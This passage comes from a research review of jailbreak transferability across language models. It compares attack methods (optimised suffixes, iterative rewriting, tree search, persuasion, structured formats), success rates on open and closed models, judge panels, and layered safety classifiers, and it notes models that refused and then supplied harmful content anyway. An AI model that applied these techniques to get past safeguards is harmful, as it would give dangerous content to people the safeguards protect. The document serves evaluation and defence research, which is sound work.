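|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 20.1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 100% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 7.3% | 6.1% |

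The same text can work almost every time on models from several companies, which no suffix in the published tests has done. But a 99% success rate on DeepSeek V4 Pro would not have helped predict the result on a closed model, because the closed results range from 0% to 100%. Knowing the model's maker and generation would have helped more. Within the Claude, Gemini and Kimi lines, the text worked far less often on the newer models in the table than on the older ones.

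The researcher wrote the template in September 2025 and began telling developers about it the same month, so some of them could have trained later models, or set filters, against this particular text. If they did, the later models' improvement is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new template. The researcher also developed the template in a chat window and checked it on four frontier models of the time, so the experiment doesn't test whether an attack developed on an open-weight model transfers to closed ones. Keeping the template secret is responsible, but it prevents anyone else from repeating the experiment.

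### What a fair transfer test needs

Nearly all of these studies take attacks that worked on the source model and test how many also work on the target. This shows whether attacks transfer, but not whether success on the source predicts success on the target. Establishing that would also require testing the attacks that failed on the source against the target.

In a hypothetical test, a developer tries 100 odd phrasings meant to make a translation app write a poem instead. On an open-weight model, 40 of them work. The developer then tries all 100 on a closed model.

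| Result on the open-weight model | Phrasings | Work on the closed model, case A | Work on the closed model, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | 40 | 10 (25%) | 10 (25%) |
| Failed | 60 | 15 (25%) | 1 (2%) |

A study that discarded the 60 failures would report 25% transfer in both cases. In case A, the open-weight result has no predictive value, because phrasings that failed on the open-weight model succeed just as often on the closed one. In case B, it is a useful screen, even though three out of four phrasings that pass it fail on the closed model. The ETH Zurich study kept only cases that worked on Qwen3-4B, so its figures for closed models correspond to the first row. Because the rates were below 2% on three of the four closed models, the practical conclusion for those three is still fairly safe. It is less safe for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where universal injections succeeded 7.7% of the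 time. When attacks transfer a quarter or half of the time, the missing results for open-weight failures matter a great deal.

Every target also needs its own **baseline without the attack**. In 2023, GPT-4 answered 8.0% of the plain requests and Claude 2 answered none, so a rate of 10% under attack would have been an increase of 2 percentage points for GPT-4 and 10 for Claude 2. Yang, Zhang and colleagues don't subtract a baseline in their main results, so some of the apparent transfer to a weak model such as Vicuna may be requests it would have answered anyway. An attack can also reduce the number of requests a model answers. In the 2026 template test, Claude Opus 4.6 fully answered 15 of the plain requests, mostly on the grounds that the information was public, but none of the same requests inside the template. Meade and colleagues' measure would record that decrease as zero, because it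 discards negative values.

The number of attempts per request has to be equal between the attack and the baseline, and between the source and target models. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) trained a model to generate new suffixes for each request, 200 in about four seconds. They reported 99% success on GPT-3.5, counting a request as a success if any of its suffixes worked. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same method's success rate rose from 83% with 50 suffixes per request to 99% with 200. If attempts were independent, a success rate of only 2.3% for each would be enough to reach 99% in 200 attempts. The GPT-3.5 result shows what an attacker who can make hundreds of queries can achieve, but it isn't comparable with the 47.4% that a single suffix reached on GPT-3.5 in 2023.

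The comparison also needs the same judge throughout. In 2023 a single suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, and in the 2025 study the average was 5.8%. This drop doesn't establish that OpenAI fixed most of the problem, because the first figure comes from phrase matching on AdvBench and the second from HarmBench's classifier on HarmBench, with different source models. Phrase matching tends to give higher rates. If the old answers still exist, regrading them with the new classifier would show how much of the drop remains under the same judge.

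Those two studies also attacked different versions of GPT-4, one from March 2023 and one from that November. A name such as "GPT-4" or "Claude" isn't enough to identify a target, so a report should give the exact version, the date of the test and the settings, including how much the model reasons. Results can rise or fall with a change of version. Liao and Sun's method did better on a newer GPT-3.5 (99%) than on an older one (90%). The researcher behind the 2026 template found Grok 4 among the easiest models to jailbreak in late 2025, but in the later test it gave fully harmful answers to only 11% of requests. Kimi K2.5 went from 99.4% to 23.5% when only a setting changed.

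Researchers should choose the attack before they look at the target, and report the failures. For each closed model, Zou and colleagues reported the better result from two Vicuna suffixes, but an attacker with one attempt could not have known in advance which suffix would do better. To their credit, they also reported the success rates of zero for Claude 2. Sestito names only the models on which HiddenLayer's technique worked, so a reader can't work out a success rate across models or for any single model.

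A report of zero successful attacks needs to include the number of attempts. If a model resists all 179 of ClearHarm's requests, with one attempt at each, the attack's true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1.7% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). An attack with that rate is of little use to someone with one attempt, but it may still work for someone who can send thousands of requests.

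It also helps to record whether the model refused or a filter stopped the request. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, scored close to zero on the template, but when reasoning was kept to a minimum, the service blocked 114 of the 179 requests before the user saw any answer. A provider can probably change a filter like that much faster than it can change the model.

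## Explanations of why jailbreaks transfer or fail to

A suffix that worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4 in 2023 almost never worked on Claude 2. One explanation for such differences is overfitting, where an attack is too closely fitted to its source model to work on others. Another is that jailbreaks transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. Some researchers think transfer depends on whether the attacker changes the model's input or the values the network computes from it.

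### Overfitting to the source model

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, measured which words most affect how a model interprets the purpose of a request. They had the model complete a short sentence about the request's intent and recorded its scores for the possible next tokens. They then deleted one token of the request at a time and measured how much the scores changed. They call the size of this change the token's perceived importance and mostly report it as a share of the total. In "please reserve a table", for example, deleting "table" would probably change the scores far more than deleting "please", so "table" would have the larger share.

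The paper's main example is a five-word request for bomb-making instructions. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, each word had a share of 19% to 22%. In the safety-trained chat version, the two words that revealed the harmful purpose had shares of 37% and 21%. Adding a 19-token GCG suffix, which accounted for 63% of the total, reduced the share of each original word to 7% or 8%. On the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the same suffix accounted for only 35%, and the attack failed.

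Lin and colleagues conclude that the suffix draws the source model's focus away from the harmful words, and that the target model recovers because it focuses on them again. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. On the larger model, the suffix clearly lost influence, but the two harmful words did not stand out again as they had without it. Their shares were 14% and 12%, while those of the three neutral words were 12% to 14%.

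The paper attributes the loss to overfitting. GCG revises a long string of tokens until they work together on one model's parameters, so the combination may fail on another model. To test how fragile such combinations are, the researchers swapped the two halves of the suffix and gave it back to the source model. The suffix's share fell from 63% to 40%. They did the same with a prompt from PAIR, in which a language model writes readable text around the request, and the added text's share fell from 67% to 49%. But word order matters in any text, so these drops are weak evidence of overfitting.

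Lin and colleagues developed PAIR and GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested them on six other models, two of them closed, using AdvBench requests. PAIR's readable prompts succeeded 56% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. GCG's success rate varied far more, from 1.4% on Llama-2-13B-Chat to 92.3% on Vicuna-13B and 96.1% on Mistral-7B. These rates count any answer without a known refusal phrase as a success. The PAIR answers scored only about 1.5 to 2.4 on a five-point scale of harmfulness, so many of the counted successes were probably harmless.

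Overfitting could explain why readable prompts gave steadier results than optimised suffixes. It doesn't explain why suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which failed on a larger version of that model, worked almost every time on Vicuna and Mistral. Suffixes that suited only their source model should have failed there too. The most likely reason is that Vicuna and Mistral had weaker safety training, so even a poorly suited attack worked. Transfer therefore depends on the target's resistance as well as on how closely the attack fits its source.

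### Models with similar representations

Angell and colleagues studied 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to StrongREJECT's 313 requests and gave all 10,329 resulting prompts to every model. Their data therefore include prompts that failed on the source model, while most transfer studies leave such prompts out. They counted 380 pairs of models, treating each direction of transfer as a separate pair.

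To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's activations at the end of every instruction, four fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in the same model. These are its nearest neighbours. Two models are similar if they tend to give the same instruction the same neighbours:

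similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model.

A toy case with four prompts and one neighbour each shows how this works.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about bread | Poem about rain | Bread recipe |
| Poem about rain | Poem about bread | Poem about bread |

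Model A groups the prompts by task, while model B puts the poem about bread next to the recipe for bread. Three of the five distinct links appear in both models, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The measure is 1 if the models share every neighbour and 0 if they share none. It uses only harmless prompts, so it does not directly compare how the models refuse.

The researchers then used the AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every successful prompt had a higher strength than every failed one. The AUROC doesn't measure how often attacks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target, and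 they were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1 even though almost all the prompts failed.

No pair of models with high similarity had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so good prediction did not require similarity. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but that result covers only six models (15 pairs), four of them from one family. Models from one developer tend to share training data and safety methods as well as representations, and any of these could make the same jailbreaks work on them.

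To address this problem, Angell and colleagues trained models to be more similar. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless instructions while preserving its own tendency to refuse harmful ones. They never used the other model's answers to harmful requests. Similarity between Gemma-2 27B and Qwen-2.5 14B rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which by the formula above means that the number of neighbours they shared rose from about 44 to 59 out of 100. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

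After the imitation training, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model transferred better to the model it imitated. This held in all three pairs, for both the fixed set of prompts and new attacks developed on the imitating model. It is stronger evidence than the correlation because each pair compares the same source model before and after training, against the same target, so differences in size, family or original safety training cannot explain the change.

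The experiment does not rule out other explanations. The researchers measured transfer only for prompts that were strong on the source, and the extra training could have changed which prompts those were. If it made the source harder to jailbreak, for example, only unusually powerful prompts would count as strong, and these might transfer better to any model. Training the source on a third model's harmless answers would test this, because it would change the source without deliberately making it more like the target. The paper also reports that transfer and similarity did not rise in step during training.

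The study tested only open-weight models, because its similarity measure requires them. The results make it plausible that an open-weight model would better predict a closed model's weaknesses if the two were similar, but they don't show how much better.

The evidence is also good for closely related models. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models fine-tuned from the same starting model. Classifiers using the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would transfer to an unseen model fine-tuned from it. Transfer to a closed model that a company built from a public one might be predictable in the same way.

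### Images that don't transfer

An attacker who has a model's parameters can adjust an image's pixels until the model complies with harmful requests. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 open-weight models. An image they developed on one model always worked on that model but had little or no effect on others. An image they developed on eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on others. Images transferred no better between models that shared a language model or an image-processing component.

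Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transferred only between nearly identical models. When they started four models from the same parameters and trained three of them on extra data, an image developed on the model without extra data partly transferred to the others. Its score for eliciting harmful and helpful answers was 40% to 60% on those models, compared with about 15% without the attack and 87.5% on the source model. Transfer also faded as a single model continued training. After two more passes through the data, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. Images developed on eight close relatives of a target usually worked almost as well on the target as on the relatives. The researchers do not claim that transferable image attacks are impossible.

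They suggest that pixels give the attacker too much freedom. The number of possible 20-token suffixes has about 100 digits, while the number of possible images at the size they used has about two million digits. With so many choices, a search can find an image that works on eight particular models without finding a weakness that other models share. Consistent with this, finding an image that worked on eight models took about as many steps as finding one that worked on a single model. This is a version of the overfitting explanation. Lin (2025) likewise argues in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that jailbreak images rely on features specific to their source model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported images that do transfer, found by restricting the search to reduce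 overfitting.

### Changing the input or the internal values

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, instead explain transfer by distinguishing input-space attacks, which change what the model receives, from representation-space attacks, which change the values inside the network. Two models may respond to the same text in the same way but store information about it differently. A change to the text can then affect both models, while a change to one model's internal values does not transfer to the other.

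They prove this for a simple network with the output

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the list of values the network computes from input x, and w is the weight it gives to each value. A second network computes the same function with rearranged values. Suppose the first turns an input into the values (3, 2) and has weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. The second stores the same values as (2, 3) and has weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3.

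If an attacker finds an input that changes the first network's values to (8, 2), the second network's values become (2, 8), and both outputs rise to 8. But if the attacker directly adds (5, 0) to each network's internal values, the first network's output rises to 8 while the second's stays at 3, because the second network's weight on the changed position is zero.

In general, if an invertible matrix Q relates the two sets of values, adding δ to them changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). These are equal only if Q happens to preserve the effect of δ. When Q is a random rotation of H values and δ is the best attack of a given size on the first network, the average size of its effect on the second, relative to the first, is about

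√(2 / (πH)).

For a network with 4,096 values, that is about 1.2%, and the effect is equally likely to go in the right or wrong direction.

The proof explains why attacks on internal values usually fail to transfer, but it doesn't show that attacks on inputs usually transfer. Input attacks transfer perfectly in the example because the two networks compute the same function. Real language models compute different functions, and GCG suffixes, which are input attacks, often fail on other models.

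Gupta and colleagues first tested the distinction between adding noise to a picture and adding it to a model's internal layers on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Noise added to the picture fooled other classifiers about as often as the one it was made for, or slightly less often. Noise added to internal layers was much less effective on other classifiers, although noise at the first layer occasionally transferred.

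In one study, researchers developed a "soft prompt" for language models, a series of vectors that are placed directly into the network before the request and need not correspond to real tokens. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model mostly had no effect on independently developed models, but they transferred consistently between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. Corresponding activations in the fine-tuned versions had cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The soft prompts' success varied considerably between runs on the source model, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits their conclusions.

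Gupta and colleagues explain why the image attacks failed to transfer by treating an image as a change to a model's internal values. In the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, one component turns an image into vectors, and an adapter passes those vectors to the language model. Text enters as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but each adapter encodes images in its own way. To test this explanation, Gupta and colleagues skipped the image component and adjusted the vectors that the adapter would have produced. These attacks transferred even though they also had a very large number of values to adjust, so the number of adjustable values alone probably can't explain why the pixel attacks failed.

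Text suffixes also transferred between models of this kind, but unevenly. The researchers developed each suffix on two models and tried it on 14 others. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the new models. Success rates tended to be higher when the target shared a language model with one of the two models used to develop the suffix.

Calling a picture an internal change is a little awkward, since the user supplies it as input. The *StructBreak* flowcharts, which succeeded on models from several companies, contained words and arrows that any capable model could read, whereas the effect of adjusted pixels depends on how a particular network encodes them. It may therefore be more useful to distinguish content that many models interpret alike from patterns that affect only one model.

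### Whether the accounts conflict

Lin and colleagues describe jailbreaks as overfitted to one model, while Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit weaknesses shared by many. Much of the disagreement arises because they studied different attacks. Lin and colleagues explain why text optimised on one model stops working on another. Angell and colleagues mostly rank a fixed collection of prompts that they did not optimise for their 20 models. An optimised attack can also combine a general element with details that suit only its source model, and only the general element would then transfer.

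Both accounts apply to optimised text. If a suffix depends on details of its source model, it should work better on a target that shares those details, and the imitation experiment found this for newly developed attacks. But similarity can't fully explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions, while transfer often works better in one. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen-2.5-3B much more often than the reverse. Llama was harder to jailbreak, so the target's resistance explains the difference more easily than similarity does.

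Ball and colleagues also propose a mechanism that could connect the two accounts. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four open-weight models and measured how far each suffix moved the activations away from the refusal direction:

push = (a · r) − (aₛ · r),

where r is the refusal direction, a is the activation for the request alone and aₛ is the activation with the suffix. Suffixes with a larger push worked on more requests. An increase of one standard deviation went with odds of success about three times higher on Llama-3.2-1B and 37 times higher on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation.

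On this view, a suffix transfers when it also suppresses the refusal signal in the target model. An overfitted suffix would suppress it only in the source model, while similar representations would make a suffix more likely to suppress it in both. Most of the evidence comes from different requests to the same model. Between models, the researchers found clear effects only from Llama to Qwen, because too few attacks succeeded from Qwen to Llama. When they changed the search to favour stronger suppression, success on Llama rose only from 1.4% to 2.1%.

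Both accounts are compatible with the distinction between inputs and internal values. The neighbour measure would give the two toy networks a similarity of 1, because rearranging the values doesn't change which inputs are close together, but an attack on their internal values would still fail to transfer. A text attack may therefore need only a target that groups inputs in a similar way, while an attack on internal values needs the values themselves to be arranged similarly.

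### What the accounts predict for structured formats

If the overfitting account is right, an ordinary data format should transfer more consistently than a GCG suffix, because it isn't fitted to one model's parameters. PAIR's more consistent results support this, although PAIR revises its prompts in response to a particular model. Small changes, such as reordering the fields of a data record, should also matter less than reordering a suffix. A researcher could still overfit by trying hundreds of readable layouts on one model and keeping the best.

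The shared-representation account predicts that a format will transfer when both models can read it and treat it similarly. It is less clear whether role markers meet this condition, because a marker with a special meaning in one model may be ordinary text to another. In *ChatInject*, however, borrowed markers tended to work better when they resembled the target model's own, which fits the account.

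Data formats, forged markers and prefills enter the model as text, so they can transfer under the input-space account, but it doesn't predict how often they will. Constrained decoding fits neither of the account's categories, because the grammar changes the output probabilities after the network computes them. A grammar should rule out the same refusals on any service that enforces it, although ruling out refusals doesn't guarantee a harmful answer.

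Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of fixed prompts in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data mixtures, changing only the random seed between the three. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models of one billion parameters. Each model answered each of 3,212 existing jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge recorded how often it did not refuse.

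| What the two models shared | Correlation between their non-refusal rates across prompts | How often the first model's most effective prompts worked on the second, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 91.9% |

The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on the first model. These prompts still worked very well on models from other runs, which supports the prediction that fixed formats transfer well. But the best of 91 jailbreak templates on the first model was also the best on the second in only 27% of pairs from different runs, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run. A tester who tried only the best template from an open-weight model could miss a more serious weakness in a closed one.

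The results also show that overfitting isn't the only source of differences between models. Nobody had optimised these prompts for any of the 150 models, yet a new random seed changed which ones worked best. When Chang, Kuo and colleagues removed the average effects of each template and each request, the gap in correlation between same-run and different-run pairs of models grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Some combinations of template and request therefore worked on one run's models but not on another's, even when the template was generally effective.

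The figure of about 92% probably overstates transfer to commercial models. All 150 models were small and had the same architecture and safety training, and the judge counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, however useless. The mixture of pretraining data had little influence on which prompts worked, but it accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed to refuse. Closed models also differ in their safety training, and in the 2026 test of a single template across 23 models, their results varied far more than would be expected from random differences between training runs.

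## Tests of deployed models and their safeguards

Researchers can use experiments on open-weight models to explain why an attack transfers, but they have to test a closed model to find out whether the attack succeeds against it. This test covers the whole system, including any classifiers the provider runs around the model.

### The AI4I study of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on three closed models from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacks used 7,826 harmful requests across ten categories and 55 subcategories, from hate speech to malware. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), reached the models through a hosted gateway and saw only their replies.

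The study used four families of attack. In tree search (TAP), an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the most promising ones and develops them for up to three rounds. In iterative rewriting (PAIR), the attacking model reads each refusal and revises its prompt. In persuasion (PAP), the attacking model rewords the request once and gets no feedback. The static disguises (h4rm3l) are six fixed transformations, including encodings, split text, role-play and the layout of an encyclopedia article.

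| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Only tree search and persuasion covered all 55 subcategories on all three models. Iterative rewriting covered 38 on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5.

The table slightly understates how well the static disguises worked, because Franco counts each disguise as a separate attempt but counts a whole tree search, with its many prompts, as one. Even if every static success was on a different request, at least one of the six disguises would have worked on only 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5, far below the rates for tree search.

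The static set leaves out most kinds of structured input, including formal query languages, output schemas, prefills and forged role markers. In *StructTransform*, SQL succeeded on 88.7% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results are good evidence that well-known encodings and role-plays no longer work on these two models, but they do not show whether a less familiar format would.

Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. Tree search failed on more than 91% of requests to every model, so that description probably doesn't fit for an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request. It fits better for an attacker who would accept any harmful answer from a large set. Such an attacker also doesn't need to search for long, because about half of the successes on both Fable models came in the first round of tree search.

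### What the judge panel changed

During the attacks, an automated scorer flagged apparent successes. Franco then gave the flagged answers to five judge models from different companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four classified it as harmful.

The next table, calculated from the study's figures, shows the success rate based on the first scorer alone. The share of flagged answers that the panel confirmed is in brackets.

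| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 15.7% (54.4%) | 8.4% (59.9%) | 9.3% (93.8%) |
| Iterative rewriting | 49.4% (15.5%) | 15.9% (29.6%) | – |
| Persuasion | 5.4% (55.2%) | 0.8% (54.1%) | 10.6% (71.8%) |

Iterative rewriting would have looked about three times as effective as tree search on Opus 4.8 without the panel, but it did slightly worse with it. The attack ran eight parallel streams of up to twelve rounds and stopped as soon as the scorer flagged a success. This gave it many chances to stop at a scoring mistake, which may explain why it produced so many false alarms.

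Gemini called 20.0% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four judges called 58.3% to 66.5% harmful. A jailbreak therefore usually needed the votes of all four other judges. An earlier version of the study used three judges. One of them confirmed 99% to 100% of flagged answers and, according to Franco, in effect decided the result alone.

Franco kept every vote, so we can see how much the threshold matters. These rates combine results from tree search and persuasion, the two attacks used on all three models.

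| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Three of five | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| Four of five | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 resisted best at every threshold. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when the threshold was one or two votes and better when it was three or more.

The panel could remove false alarms but could not find harmful answers that the first scorer had missed. This matters most for tree search on Fable 5.1, where the attacking model scored its own attempts. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the answers that the attacking model flagged, which may mean that the model flagged only clear cases and missed more of the others. The true rate could therefore exceed the measured 8.75% by more than the other two models' true rates exceed their measured rates.

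No one has checked the results by hand on a large scale. Franco read a small random sample of Fable 5.1's answers to persuasion prompts, drawn from those that all five judges had labeled harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway. Phrase matching would have counted many of these as failed attacks, and so might a person who read only the first lines.

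### Why the newest model did worst

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models, yet it had the highest success rate at the study's main threshold. Most of the increase from Fable 5 came from persuasion, where the rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%.

Part of that rise may be due to the attacker. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacking model, Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B. Both attackers were open-weight models that others had edited to stop them refusing. The comparison therefore changes both the target and the attacker, and a better writer would produce more persuasive prompts. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the rates by a similar factor, whereas success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. But a newer model could improve at persuasion more than at search. Franco also supports the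 argument by putting the gap between the two models under tree search at "exactly zero" once empty replies are excluded, but the paper's own table gives 9.74% and 12.07%. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible and its size uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but nobody has done so.

The models also returned empty replies at different rates, which further complicates the comparison. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. Among the attempts that returned text, tree search had similar success rates on Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), while persuasion success rates still differed widely across the three models (3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%). Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage against tree search came largely from declining to reply.

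However, an attack that gets no reply has still failed. Many of the empty replies may have come from a classifier that blocked the exchange, since a model's own refusal normally contains words. If so, the recalculated rates are closer to a measure of the model without its outside defences. That measure is still imperfect because each system's blocks removed a different set of prompts.

The models were also weak in different subjects. With the two attacks combined, cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. Requests for help exploiting software flaws succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on the Fable models. The attacks succeeded most often on Fable 5.1 when requests involved psychological manipulation (45.6%), and on Fable 5 when they involved misinformation (21.7%). The success rate of cybersecurity requests on one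 model would therefore have been a poor guide to the attacks' success even on its successor from the same company.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many fixed techniques worked on three generations of Claude. The security firm 0DIN, which collects reports of jailbreaks, tested those it already had and found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before the testing was complete. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in jailbreaks. The fall from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 agrees with Franco's results for static disguises.

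### Classifiers outside the model

Cybersecurity is also the area in which Anthropic gave Fable 5 especially strict classifiers. The company's main published work on such systems concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer while the language model was still writing it. They wrote a "constitution" describing permitted and forbidden content and used it to generate large amounts of training data. If a new threat appears, developers can amend the constitution and generate new examples.

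The original system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes meant to reduce the computing it needs and make it harder to defeat.

The first change was a new "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the question. The line "let it rest for an hour, then heat it gently" could come from a bread recipe or from something dangerous, and a classifier can't distinguish the two from the answer alone.

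They then added a first stage that uses little compute to check all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage adds some computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so this stage can be oversensitive.

Finally, they replaced the first-stage model with a linear probe, the same kind of simple classifier that Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion. At each token t, the probe computes

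zₜ = w · aₜ + b,

where aₜ is the list of activations from all of the guarded model's layers and w and b are learned values. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Since the guarded model has already computed its activations, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. By the paper's estimate for Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a classifier needs about 8 billion.

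If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination worked better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. An attacker cannot rebuild this probe on an open-weight model, since it depends on the activations of one closed model.

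Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful requests in a subject. Testers tried to get the model to answer eight questions about weapons. The researchers called a jailbreak high-risk if it made the model answer more than five of them at least half as fully as a model without safeguards, according to an automated rubric. The table gives costs relative to the researchers' own version of the older design.

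| System | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Relative cost | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is large and well supported. The evidence for greater resistance is weaker, because high-risk jailbreaks were rare under every system. At the oldest design's rate, testers would find an average of about 3.7 in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the rate for two stages without a probe, they would find one or none almost half the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through.

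The pattern is similar for the most serious failures. Four jailbreaks of the oldest design drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the normal detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. One jailbreak of the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Testers in the paid program found none for either two-stage system, although they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with a probe. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks of the version without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. A system that withstands a bounty program may therefore still fail against more skilled attackers.

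The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the system recording its decisions in the background. One query in 2,000 is a low rate, but the paper doesn't report how many of those refusals were mistakes. The rate is also slightly higher than those of the two middle designs, and the improvement over the older design is much smaller when measured against 0.073% rather than the original 0.38%.

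Attacks that got past the older classifiers often made the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. This difference suggests that an attacker could find a method with a smaller loss, and later tests of Opus 4.6 measured a loss of only 2% under an attack that defeats classifiers.

### The suspension of Fable 5

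Fable 5 is an example of how quickly a provider can change these defences. Before Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to the model after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July.

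Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. By the logic of the Frontier Model Forum's draft ratings, that would mean the bypass gave little or no capability gain. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders could repeat the comparison with other models.

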